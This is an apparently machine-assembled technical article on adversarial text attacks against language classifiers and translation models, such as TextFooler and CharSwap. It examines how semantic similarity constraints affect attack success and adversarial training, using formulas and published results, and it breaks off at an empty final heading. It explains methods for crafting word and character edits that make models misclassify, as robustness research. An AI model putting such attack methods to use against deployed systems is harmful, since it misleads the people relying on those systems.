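# Semantic similarity constraints in adversarial text attacks and their effect on adversarial training

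## What text attacks, similarity limits and adversarial training are

An adversarial text attack edits a text until a language model that handled the original correctly gets the edited version wrong. The model under attack is called the victim model. The edited text counts as an adversarial example only if the correct answer has stayed the same, since otherwise the model has made no mistake. Researchers use these attacks to test how easily a model fails, and they also train models on the edited texts in the hope of making them more resistant. Most attacks include a rule that keeps the edited text close in meaning to the original. This rule makes attacks succeed less often and take more computing time, and whether it is worthwhile may depend on whether the aim is to test a model or to train one.

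*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents an open-source library of text attacks, gives an example. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labeled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changed the label to negative with 100% confidence, though any human reader would still call the sentence positive.

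### Why text has no invisible edit

The idea of an adversarial example came from image recognition. There the attacker adds a pattern of noise η to an image x, choosing it to raise the victim's loss J, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label y:

maximise J(x + η, y) subject to ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε

The condition means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. If ε is small enough, the picture looks the same to a person, so nobody has to check that it still shows a cat.

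*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) describes several problems that arise when the victim model's input is text. Text is discrete, so no word lies a thousandth of the way from "good" to "bad", and a small step away from a word's numerical representation usually lands on no word at all. Readers can see every edit. Worse, one edit can reverse the meaning, as when the attacker deletes a "not" from a film review. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly". Only one word changes, but a translation system that then produces a quite different sentence is working correctly.

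Text attacks therefore need another way to define closeness. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page in the TextAttack library's documentation, distinguishes attacks that try to keep the text visually similar, mostly through typos, from those that try to keep its meaning similar, mostly through synonyms. A spellchecker can undo many of the typos. Synonym attacks are harder to undo and depend much more on an automatic judgement of what a text means.

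### The four parts of an attack

The TextAttack library builds every attack from a goal function, a set of allowed edits (the "transformation"), a list of constraints and a search method. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) write F for the victim model, x for the original text and x′ for the edited text. The goal function G(F, x′) is true when the attack achieves its aim, which for a classifier is usually any wrong label. Each constraint C₁(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′) is true or false, and x′ must satisfy all of them. The search method decides which edits to try and in what order, using queries (calls to the victim).

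In the "Spotless" example, the goal was to get any label other than positive, and the only edit allowed was replacing a word with a near neighbour. The constraints included a matching part of speech and a minimum similarity score. The search method, taken from an attack called TextFooler, started with the words that most affected the prediction.

Changing one part of an attack while holding the others fixed shows what that part does. In *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey of attacks that change individual words or characters, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) note that weaker constraints raise the success rate but produce worse examples. An attacker who may replace a word with any other word succeeds most easily, but the resulting text is likely to be ungrammatical and to have lost its original meaning. A similarity check uses no queries to the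 victim model, because it runs on the attacker's own machine. However, it takes computing time and rejects some edits that would have fooled the victim, so the search may take longer.

Attack success rate and after-attack accuracy summarise most attack results, and they have different denominators. The TextAttack documentation gives an example in which DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, is run on 200 film-review sentences. The victim model misclassified 43 of them before any attack, which left 157 to attack. The attack succeeded on 128 of these, for an attack success rate of 128/157, or 81.5%. The victim still classified the other 29 correctly, so its after-attack accuracy was 29/200, or 14.5%. A successful attack changed 15.5% of the words on average, about three in a sentence of nineteen, and took 32.7 queries.

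### Four ways to control similarity

Write Sim(x, x′) for any score that rises as two texts get closer in meaning, and f(x′) for the label that the victim gives to the edited text. An attacker can demand a minimum score:

find x′ such that f(x′) ≠ y and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

The attack rejects any edit that scores below ε, even if it fools the victim model. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) express the same rule as a maximum distance, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a minimum similarity of 0.8 becomes a maximum distance of 0.2. The choice of ε matters a great deal, and attacks differ widely in where they set it. For example, BERT-Attack and BAE both take their replacement words from BERT and check the result with the same sentence encoder. But in the TextAttack versions, Morris and colleagues give BERT-Attack a minimum cosine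 similarity of 0.2 over the whole text and BAE one of about 0.94 over a 15-word window.

A weighted term penalises low similarity without forbidding it:

maximise α · Gain(x′) + (1 − α) · Sim(x, x′), with α between 0 and 1

Gain(x′) can be the drop in the victim model's confidence in the correct label. Early image attacks used objectives of the same form. According to Zhang and colleagues, the first of these attacks minimised λ‖η‖² + J(x + η, y′), a weighted sum of the size of the noise η and the loss with respect to a chosen wrong label y′.

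The third approach makes similarity itself the thing to maximise and caps the number of queries at B:

maximise Sim(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ y and at most B queries

Raina and Gales measure how easy an input is to attack by the smallest distance at which a permitted edit changes the prediction. This is nearly the same quantity, but without the cap. They point out that finding it by running attacks repeatedly is slow and takes a lot of computation. The cap B limits that computation.

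Finally, an attacker can drop the similarity score and keep only an edit budget of k words:

maximise J(x′, y) subject to at most k changed words

Counting words costs almost nothing. But "friendly" for "adversarial" fits a budget of one.

A made-up example shows how much these rules can differ. Suppose a classifier with two labels is 95% confident that "A warm, funny film" is positive. To change the label, an edit has to lower that confidence by more than 0.45. The attacker has three candidate edits.

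| Edited text | Words changed | Fall in confidence | Similarity | Victim fooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A warm, amusing film | 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | no |
| A balmy, amusing film | 2 | 0.50 | 0.85 | yes |
| A warm, peculiar film | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | yes |

With a minimum similarity of 0.8, the attacker chooses "balmy, amusing". Maximising similarity leads to the same text if the attacker has enough queries to reach it. A limit of one changed word leaves "peculiar", which takes "funny" in the wrong sense and may no longer be praise. In the weighted sum, the weight α needs tuning as much as the minimum does, because it changes which text scores highest. At α = 0.5 that text is "peculiar" with 0.75, and at α = 0.3 it is "balmy, amusing" with 0.745. At α = 0.1 it is "warm, amusing" with 0.84, which does not fool the victim.

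### Measures of similarity

Some measures compare only the original word and its replacement. They can use word vectors, which are lists of numbers, often 300 per word, that a program learns from the contexts in which each word appears. Antonyms appear in much the same contexts, so their vectors are often similar. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) reports that in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, "cheaper" and "inexpensive" were among the nearest neighbours of "expensive", and "west" was the nearest neighbour of "east". Counter-fitting corrects this by adjusting finished vectors to minimise the sum of three penalties. If d is 1 minus the cosine of two vectors, each known antonym pair has a penalty of max(0, 1 − d), which pushes the two words apart until their vectors are at right angles. Each known synonym pair has a penalty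 of d, which pulls the words together. The third penalty applies when words that used to be neighbours drift apart, so that the rest of the space keeps its shape. The procedure took under two minutes on a laptop and raised the correlation of GloVe with human rankings of word similarity from 0.41 to 0.58. Many synonym attacks draw their replacements from counter-fitted vectors. However, each word still has only one vector, so both meanings of "funny" share it.

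A sentence encoder turns the whole text into one vector. The attacker then computes the cosine similarity u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖) between the vectors for the original and the edited text. Many attacks use the encoder from *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018), which outputs 512 numbers. The more accurate of its two versions is a transformer, the architecture behind BERT. Its scores have a correlation of 0.782 with human similarity ratings, but its computing time grows with the square of the sentence length. The other version averages word vectors before processing them. Its correlation is 0.719, but its computing time grows only in proportion to length, which matters when an attack scores thousands of candidates. To get these correlations, Cer and colleagues converted the cosine to an angle-based score, 1 − arccos(cosine)/π, which worked better on average than the raw cosine.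 On this scale a cosine of 0.5 becomes 0.67, and a minimum of 0.9 corresponds to a cosine of 0.95, so a threshold is hard to interpret without knowing which scale it uses.

Character overlap measures similarity without a trained model. The chrF score counts the short character sequences that two texts share, combining precision (the share of the edited text's sequences that appear in the original) with recall (the share of the original's sequences that remain in the edited text). Michel and colleagues found that chrF had a correlation of 0.586 with human ratings of attacked French sentences, compared with 0.415 for BLEU, a common translation score that counts matching word sequences. A third of those sentences contained deliberate typos, which favors a character-based score because a misspelling such as "Jiullet" keeps much of "Juillet". chrF handles synonyms poorly because words such as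 "Perfect" and "Spotless" share hardly any sequences.

BERTScore works word by word but takes context into account. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, run both texts through BERT or a similar model, which gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a vector that depends on its neighbours. Each token is then paired with the most similar token in the other text:

R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, x′ⱼ), P = (1/|x′|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, x′ⱼ), F = 2PR / (P + R)

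Here |x| is the number of tokens in x. In practice the raw scores fall in a narrow range, so the paper offers a rescaled version, (F − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of a million pairs of random sentences. If b were 0.8, a raw score of 0.9 would become 0.5.

### Adversarial training and the inherited label

*Adversarial training* means training a model on adversarial examples paired with the labels of their originals. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a study of image classifiers, framed it as one optimisation problem inside another. For text it reads:

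minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of max { L(f_θ(x′), y) : x′ in S(x) }

θ stands for the model's parameters, L for its loss and S(x) for the set of edited versions of x that the attacker may use. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the permitted edit that hurts the current model most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds. A similarity limit enters through S(x), because a stricter limit makes that set smaller. Nobody can search the set exhaustively. A sentence of 20 words with ten possible replacements for each has 11²⁰ versions, more than 10²⁰, so in practice a search method finds a bad case and not the worst one.

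Many projects take the simpler approach of attacking a trained model once, adding the successful examples to the training set and training again. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, warns that this gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack. Other methods fall in between. The TextAttack library replaces the training texts with attacked versions and regenerates them periodically as the model changes. Michel and colleagues attack at every training step and minimise (1 − λ)·L(x, y) + λ·L(x′, y), a weighted average of the losses on the original text and its edited version.

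Both halves of that blend use the same label y. All these methods assume that the edited text keeps the original's label, and nobody relabels it. Similarity serves as a proxy for label preservation, but an edit can preserve one without the other. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes modern English from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Conversely, replacing "splendid score" with "splendid cast" in a film review changes the meaning but leaves the review just as positive. Similarity measures don't take the label into account, and in 2021 Roth and colleagues judged that the automatic ones were not yet close to human judgement even of meaning.

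If the edit changes the correct label, the pair (x′, y) is a mislabelled training example. Suppose a team adds 1,000 adversarial examples to a training set, and the correct label has changed in 20% of them. The model then trains on 800 useful examples and 200 mislabelled ones. The mislabelled examples make up 1.8% of the data if the set also contains 10,000 clean originals, and 10% if it contains 1,000. If the adversarial examples replace the originals, 20% of the data is mislabelled.

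If a similarity check removes 150 of the 200 bad examples and 400 of the 800 good ones, the error rate among the added examples falls from 20% to 11%, but only 450 examples remain. The team would need to generate about 2,200 examples before filtering to end up with 1,000. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much computation the extra attacks take and how much harm mislabelled examples do.

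These errors may do more harm than their percentages indicate, because they are not random. The inner maximisation selects texts on which the model has a high loss under the old label. If the attack removes a "not" from a review, a model that handles negation correctly will have a high loss because its prediction is right and the old label is now wrong. If most of the 200 errors are of this kind, training pushes the model towards ignoring negation, and a low average error rate would not reveal this.

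Three separate questions apply to any attack, with or without a similarity limit: whether its examples are valid errors, how many queries to the victim model and how much time for similarity checks they require, and whether training on them helps. If the 1,000 examples above came from attacks on 1,250 inputs, the reported success rate would be 80% but the rate of valid errors would be 64%, and people would have to check the labels to find the second figure. Examples that are valid, or that take few queries and little time to produce, may still not help in training.

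How much adversarial training appears to help depends on which attack is used to test the model. In their TextAttack experiments, Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM, a small classifier of an older type, on 3,000 sentences. After training against TextFooler, its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 2% to 30%. However, its accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 77% to 62%, and it also did worse than before under two other attacks, one based on typos and one on word swaps. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), by contrast, reports a faster attack whose examples made models more robust to several kinds of attack and could also raise their accuracy on ordinary text.

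## Training translation models on constrained and unconstrained attacks

In 2019 Michel and colleagues made an early direct comparison of adversarial training with and without a rule meant to protect meaning. They trained translation models on two kinds of attack, one that could only misspell words and one that could replace any word with any other. Training on the misspellings made the models more resistant to misspellings and hardly changed how well they translated ordinary text. Training on the unrestricted edits made them slightly less resistant to misspellings, and it hurt ordinary translation when the training data included no clean text.

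Translation is a hard case for inherited labels because the label, or reference translation, is a whole sentence written by a person. If an attack changes the meaning of the source sentence, the reference is usually wrong.

### A score for both sides of the translation

The study's criterion is that an adversarial example should preserve the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of its translation. Write y for the reference and M(x) for the victim model's translation of x. Two numbers, both between 0 and 1, measure the two halves of the criterion, and S is their sum:

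source similarity: s = Sim(x, x′)

relative loss: d = [Sim(y, M(x)) − Sim(y, M(x′))] / Sim(y, M(x)), or 0 if the score did not fall

S = s + d

Dividing by the original score makes results comparable across languages, since a model that translates French well starts from a higher score, and so can lose more, than one that translates Czech poorly. If S is above 1, d is greater than 1 − s, so the translation has lost more of its meaning than the source has. An attack that changes nothing has s = 1 and d = 0, which gives S = 1, so any attack with a lower S scores worse than leaving the sentence alone.

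In one successful attack, three typos in "Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès" gave a source similarity of 0.81. They changed the translation from "They direct it directly by engaging more cases" to "de plus", a relative loss (d) of 0.84, so S was 1.65. The measure can also miss damage. Two typos in "C'était en Juillet 1969" changed the output from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". The new output omits the month, but d was 0, apparently because the reference translation begins with "This is".

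### One word swap under three rules

The attacker needs access to the model's parameters. It looks for edits that make the model likely to get the next word of the reference wrong, even when it has all the earlier words right:

maximise J(x′) = Σₜ log(1 − p(yₜ | x′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

With a vocabulary of 40,000 words, trying every replacement in a 20-word sentence would take 800,000 runs of the model. The attack estimates the effects instead. If wᵢ is the vector of the word at position i and v is the vector of a candidate replacement, then

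estimated gain = (v − wᵢ) · ∇J

where ∇J, the gradient with respect to wᵢ, gives the direction in which J rises fastest. One matrix multiplication scores every candidate at every position. The estimate is most reliable for small steps, so it may be poor for a word whose vector is far from the original.

The unconstrained version accepts any word in the vocabulary. The kNN version (for "k nearest neighbours") accepts only the ten words whose vectors in the victim model are closest to the original word's. These words are more likely to be related in meaning, and the estimate is more accurate for them. CharSwap swaps two neighbouring letters inside a word until the result is no longer in the vocabulary. If that fails, or the word is too short, it repeats the last letter. For "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the unconstrained attack replaced the first word with "construisant" ("building"),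 kNN replaced it with "interrogez" ("interrogate"), which is hardly a synonym, and CharSwap changed it to "Puorquoi".

Both rules limit which words the attack may use, which takes very little computation to check. Neither requires a minimum similarity score, and the researchers use the score only to evaluate the result.

### Which score agrees with people

To choose that score, Michel and colleagues had people rate 900 pairs of original and attacked French sentences, 300 for each version of the attack. Each attacked sentence had one, two or three changed words. The scale ran from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (same meaning, both well formed). Two people rated each pair, and a third settled disagreements. Raters also compared 1,200 English translations with their references. The candidate scores were chrF, BLEU and METEOR. METEOR matches words, including those that share a stem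 and, where a language has the resources, synonyms. The table gives each score's correlation with the ratings.

| Sentences rated | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French sources, all | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| French sources, unconstrained | 0.274 | 0.572 | 0.599 |
| French sources, kNN | 0.534 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| French sources, CharSwap | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |
| English translations, all | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

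chrF came first throughout, though its lead over METEOR in English was too small to be statistically significant. Within each type of attack it led METEOR by only 0.02 to 0.06, compared with 0.15 over all the French pairs. Much of the overall lead probably comes from scoring typos as a group above word replacements. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, points out that chrF does more than count edits, because it also led among sentences with the same number of changed words. But it agreed least with people on the typos themselves.

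Newer scores do better, at least for judging translations. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), the trained neural networks MetricX and COMET agreed with human judgements substantially better than BLEU or ChrF++, a variant of chrF.

### How the ranking changes

The attacks changed three words per sentence in talks translated from French, German and Czech into English. The victims were LSTMs and transformers, each in a word-based version and in one that splits rare words into pieces. These are the average chrF results for the word-based LSTM translating from French:

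| Attack | Source similarity | Relative loss | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconstrained | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| CharSwap | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |
| kNN | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |

The unconstrained attack damages the translation most. When preservation of the source meaning is also counted, CharSwap ranks first, because it does 0.020 less damage than the unconstrained attack but scores 0.123 higher on similarity. kNN does 0.104 less damage and scores only 0.033 higher, so it ranks below the unconstrained attack even though its constraint is intended to protect meaning. Results for the other models and languages are much the same. CharSwap's S was above 1 in all twelve combinations of language, network and vocabulary, while kNN beat the unconstrained attack in only two.

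CharSwap's lead depends partly on the choice of score, since chrF favours typos over word replacements. By METEOR, kNN preserved the Czech and German sources better than CharSwap did, though not the French ones. The human ratings partly support the chrF ranking, because 90% of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 0.78, and only CharSwap's average is above that. But people wouldn't necessarily give most pairs above 0.78 a 4 or 5.

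The victim's vocabulary also affects how much damage an attack does. A word-based model replaces every word outside its vocabulary with the same placeholder, so it can't connect "Puorquoi" to "Pourquoi", though a person easily can. The spelling still has some effect, because the system fills placeholders in its output by copying words from the source. With an LSTM that used pieces of words instead, CharSwap's relative loss on French fell from 0.236 to 0.198.

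### Training on the attacks

Michel and colleagues ran the training experiment on only the word-based LSTM, using only the unconstrained and CharSwap attacks. At every training step they changed three words in each sentence, choosing all three from a single gradient calculation, which kept training time below twice the normal. They minimised a weighted average of the losses on the clean and attacked sentences, with weight λ on the attacked ones. At λ = 0.5 both losses count equally, and at λ = 1 the model learns only from attacked sentences.

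The table shows chrF on clean test sentences (higher is better) and the relative loss under CharSwap attacks in percent (lower is better).

| Training | Clean, Czech | Clean, German | Clean, French | Loss, Czech | Loss, German | Loss, French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 44.21 | 49.30 | 55.67 | 24.11 | 24.94 | 23.60 |
| Unconstrained, λ = 1 | 41.38 | 46.15 | 53.39 | 25.99 | 26.24 | 25.67 |
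| CharSwap, λ = 1 | 43.74 | 48.85 | 55.60 | 16.46 | 17.19 | 15.72 |
| Unconstrained, λ = 0.5 | 43.68 | 48.60 | 55.55 | 26.52 | 27.26 | 24.92 |
| CharSwap, λ = 0.5 | 44.57 | 49.14 | 55.88 | 20.41 | 20.24 | 16.08 |

Training on unconstrained attacks alone lowered scores on clean text by 2.3 to 3.2 points, while training on CharSwap attacks lowered them by at most 0.5. The researchers think this is probably because the unconstrained attack creates mislabelled pairs. For example, it changes "Why do this?" to "Building do this?", but the model is still trained to produce the original reference translation. Mixing in clean sentences removed most of the drop. With λ = 0.5, training on unconstrained attacks lowered scores by at most 0.7 points.

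A year earlier, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) had found in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* that their models needed to train on clean examples as well as attacked ones to translate clean text well. The CharSwap result at λ = 1 suggests that models can do without the clean examples when the edits preserve meaning. But the earlier attack changed every word in the sentence and CharSwap changed three, so CharSwap's milder edits may explain some of the difference.

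The gap is wider on robustness. CharSwap training at λ = 1 cut the damage from CharSwap attacks by about a third in all three languages, whereas unconstrained training increased it by 1.3 to 2.4 points at either weight. However, the test used only CharSwap attacks, and only one of the two models had been trained on them. Resistance to one kind of noise often does not transfer to another. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a French model on random letter noise, its BLEU on that noise rose from 4.75 to 36.10, but its BLEU on keyboard typos fell from 12.12 to 8.31.

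Besides preserving meaning for a human reader, CharSwap differs from the other training attack by putting three placeholders for unknown words into every sentence. Training on it teaches a word-based model to translate around missing words, much like word dropout, an older technique that deletes random words during training. This practice may have helped the model regardless of whether the typos preserved meaning. The study did not include a model trained on kNN attacks, which would have helped separate the two explanations because kNN restricts replacements without creating unknown words.

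For word-level models of that period, the experiment is good evidence that training only on unrestricted edits paired with the original reference translations harms ordinary translation, and that training on typos protects against the same typos with little loss of ordinary translation quality. It is much weaker evidence that preserving meaning is what makes a model robust.

### Later models and other ways to keep the label right

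CharSwap did less well when it was retested on transformers. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that CharSwap training slightly lowered BLEU on clean text, from 42.72 to 42.53 for Chinese to English and from 27.94 to 27.54 on one English-German test set. On noisy English text from the internet, translated into French, the training raised BLEU from 35.02 to 35.59.

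Their own method lets the meaning change and edits the reference to match. When it replaces "support" with "oppose" in a Chinese sentence about government measures, it makes the same change in the English reference. To find edits that hurt the model, it translates the edited sentence into the other language and back, and looks for a large loss compared with the original. A second round trip, starting from the translation, filters out cases where the backward translator caused the loss. Training on these pairs gave 43.48 on clean Chinese, 28.37 on clean German and 36.36 on the noisy English. The gains are modest, and the method needs a backward translator, a word aligner and two more language models. Still, the results show that a training example can be useful without staying close to the original, provided that its label is changed to match.

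Typos are also a smaller problem for newer translation models. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, swapped neighbouring letters at random and estimated how many COMET points a model would lose if every word had a typo. From French to English, the estimated loss was 66 points for a small model trained only on that language pair, 21 for the large multilingual model NLLB, and 6 for GPT-3.5. On clean text, the three scored within half a point of each other. None of the open models in the study had training designed for robustness. Random typos are milder than ones chosen with the model's gradient, however, and *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) still reports noticeable drops under realistic typos in both small and large models among the 18 open ones tested.

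Some recent attacks on translation do not use the original reference. Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, swap words using gradients, much as the 2019 attack did, but require only that the result be fluent. Their method turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today". The change in meaning does not invalidate their evaluation, because they score each translation directly against the new source sentence. The average score fell from 0.93 to 0.82, compared with 0.88 for paraphrases. They aim to build a harder test set, and anyone who wanted to train a translation model on these sentences would need new references.

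Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, also score without a reference but keep a loose similarity term. They train a language model to rewrite sentences to be harder to translate, and the reward includes a fixed bonus if the cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.70 and a fixed penalty if it is lower. In an earlier version, the reward increased with similarity to the original, so the model made only minimal edits, and its output degenerated into a few repeated phrases sooner. With the fixed threshold, human ratings of translation quality fell from 56.5 to 41.3 out of 100, while ratings of the English sentences' grammar fell by less than 3 points.

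## TextFooler and the minimum similarity score

The 2019 translation study used similarity scores only to grade finished attacks. TextFooler, an attack on classifiers, uses a score during the search and rejects every edit that scores below a minimum. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented it in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, where it cut BERT's accuracy on five classification tasks from 86–98% to 7–19%. On film reviews, removing the minimum made the attack somewhat more successful and reduced its queries by about a fifth. But they collected human ratings only for examples made with the minimum, so the experiment is much better evidence of how the minimum hinders the attack than of how it helps preserve meaning.

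### How the attack works

The attacker can't look inside the victim model and sees only its confidence in each label. Write p_y(x) for the confidence that text x has label y. TextFooler first deletes each word wᵢ in turn and measures how far the confidence in the correct label falls:

importance of wᵢ = p_y(x) − p_y(x without wᵢ)

If deleting a word changes the predicted label to another label z, the attack adds the rise in confidence in z to that word's score, which moves the word up the ranking. It then removes very common words from the ranking. According to TextAttack, whose library includes a re-implementation of TextFooler, the released program's list of common words contains "not", "no" and "never", so TextFooler cannot delete or replace these negations.

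The attack then works down the ranking. For each word, it takes these steps:

1. Fetch up to 50 words whose counter-fitted vectors have a cosine above 0.7 with the vector of the original word.
2. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text, score the result with the Universal Sentence Encoder, and discard candidates that do not exceed the minimum ε.
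4. Query the victim on the texts that are left.
5. If any of them changes the label, stop and return the one most similar to the original. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers confidence in the correct label the most, and go on to the next word.

If no candidate lowers the confidence, the attack leaves the word unchanged. It never returns to a word, which keeps the number of queries down. Against BERT, it used an average of 166 queries on MR, a set of film-review sentences averaging 20 words. About 20 of those queries were for ranking the words, and the rest were for testing replacements. On fake-news articles averaging 885 words, it used an average of 4,403 queries.

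One successful attack altered the sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality" by replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The victim model then labeled the sentence positive instead of negative.

### Which text the check compares

The paper's prose and printed algorithm differ on step 3. In the prose, the attack compares each candidate text with the original. In the algorithm, it compares each candidate with the current draft, which already contains the earlier replacements, and uses the original only to choose among candidates that change the label. TextAttack's version also compares candidates with the current draft, and *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) describes the attack as making that comparison too.

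Suppose the attack changes "a sharp, cool thriller" to "a keen, cool thriller" and then to "a keen, chilly thriller". The second similarity check compares the last two texts, which differ by one word. No check compares the last text with the first, so small losses of similarity can add up.

If one comparison allows an angle of at most θ between two sentence vectors, the angle between the original and the draft after n replacements can be as large as nθ. According to TextAttack's notes on the released program, the limit is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.88. In the worst case, where every step is in the same direction, the cosine would fall to 0.54 after two steps and 0.07 after three. If each step is at right angles to the ones before it, the cosines multiply, giving 0.68 after three steps. Three steps is realistic, since TextFooler changed 16.7% of the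 words in MR sentences when attacking BERT.

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* gives this comparison as one reason why TextFooler succeeds more often than other attacks. In its experiments, comparing every draft with the original and training the victim on augmented data reduced the success rate from 84.99% to 16.11% in one case and from 90.47% to 13.74% in another. The two changes were made together, so these figures don't show how much of the drop came from fixing the comparison.

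The released program also sets the minimum cosine between word vectors to 0.5, where the paper gives 0.7. It should divide the angle between sentence vectors by π, as Cer and colleagues did, but it doesn't, so a minimum that looks like 0.5 is 0.84 on the correct angular scale. TextAttack's version checks a window of 15 words around the replacement. An option in its *Sentence Encoder Class* automatically gives a perfect score to texts shorter than the window, and the TextFooler settings turn this option on. With this version, Morris and colleagues got a success rate of 88.7% against BERT on MR, close to the 86.7% they list as the original result, so the settings are probably about right.

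### Removing the check

To measure the effect of the check, Jin and colleagues removed step 3 and attacked BERT again. They used MR, IMDB (which has longer reviews), and two sets of sentence pairs, SNLI and MNLI. For each pair, the victim has to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Each cell of the table shows the result with the check, then without it. The success rates are calculated from BERT's accuracy before and after the attack.

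| Dataset | Average length in words | After-attack accuracy, % | Attack success rate, % | Words changed, % | Queries | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MR | 20 | 11.5 → 6.2 | 86.6 → 92.8 | 16.7 → 14.8 | 166 → 131 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| IMDB | 215 | 13.6 → 11.2 | 85.0 → 87.7 | 6.1 → 4.0 | 1,134 → 884 | 0.86 → 0.82 |
| SNLI | 8 | 4.0 → 3.6 | 95.5 → 96.0 | 18.5 → 18.3 | 60 → 57 | 0.45 → 0.44 |
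| MNLI | 11 | 9.6 → 7.9 | 88.7 → 90.7 | 15.2 → 14.5 | 78 → 70 | 0.57 → 0.56 |

The similarity check made the attack slightly harder on every dataset. On MR, it lowered the success rate by about six percentage points and raised the number of queries by 27%. Choosing which words to replace by their importance had a much larger effect. When the attack kept the check but replaced randomly chosen words, BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR rose from 11.5% to 68.3%.

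The similarity check uses no queries, but it changes how many the attack needs. In the printed algorithm, the check comes before the query, so a rejected candidate uses no query and removing the check increases the number of queries per word. (The paper's prose puts the query first, in which case the check saves no queries.) The total number of queries still fell without the check because the attack found a working replacement sooner and had to change fewer words.

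Without the check, the attack still applies the other two filters, so every replacement is a near neighbour in the counter-fitted space and should be the same part of speech. The experiment therefore shows what a sentence-level check adds to word-level rules, but provides little evidence about an attack with no rules on meaning.

The check did change which replacements the attack chose. In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", the attack replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the check was on and with "diction" when it was off. In "like a south of the border melrose place", it replaced "place" with "spot" when the check was on and with "mise" when it was off. "Spot" fits the grammar better, but both replacements lose the reviewer's allusion to the television series *Melrose Place*.

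A limit on the number of words changed would not do the same job as the similarity check, because it would not limit how much similarity is lost with each change. When the check was removed in the ablation, the attack on MR changed fewer words, but similarity still fell. The loss per changed word was about a third greater on MR and about twice as great on IMDB. Jin and colleagues did find that the share of words changed predicted the similarity score very closely, with an r² of 0.94 for classification and 0.97 for sentence pairs, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit. However, that fit seems to use averages for each dataset and victim model.

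The size of the loss in similarity depends on the scale. Jin and colleagues describe their scores as cosines, but if the reported averages come from the same function as the check, which omits the division by π, then 0.65 and 0.58 on MR correspond to cosines of 0.94 and 0.91. They also use the Universal Sentence Encoder both to enforce the rule and to measure its effect, so texts that pass the check will tend to get higher scores, whether or not a person would think them closer in meaning.

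### Why the check hardly matters on SNLI

On SNLI, removing the similarity check lowered after-attack accuracy by only 0.4 points and similarity by 0.01. Jin and colleagues explain that SNLI sentences generally have fewer than 20 tokens, and that the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in short texts.

The 15-word window suggests a simpler reason. The attack edits only the hypotheses, which average eight words in SNLI, so most would pass the similarity check automatically, and removing it should have little effect. MNLI hypotheses are slightly longer, averaging 11 words, and the effect there is slightly larger.

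The similarity scores also fit this explanation. Even with the check enabled, the average on SNLI was 0.45, below the nominal minimum of 0.5. The accumulated effect of successive replacements can't easily explain this, because the attack changed only about one and a half words per hypothesis, and the first replacement is always compared with the original. The low average is much easier to explain if the check was usually skipped. In that case, SNLI is weak evidence about the effect of a similarity constraint, since most of its sentences may have had no sentence-level constraint to remove.

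### What the human judges found

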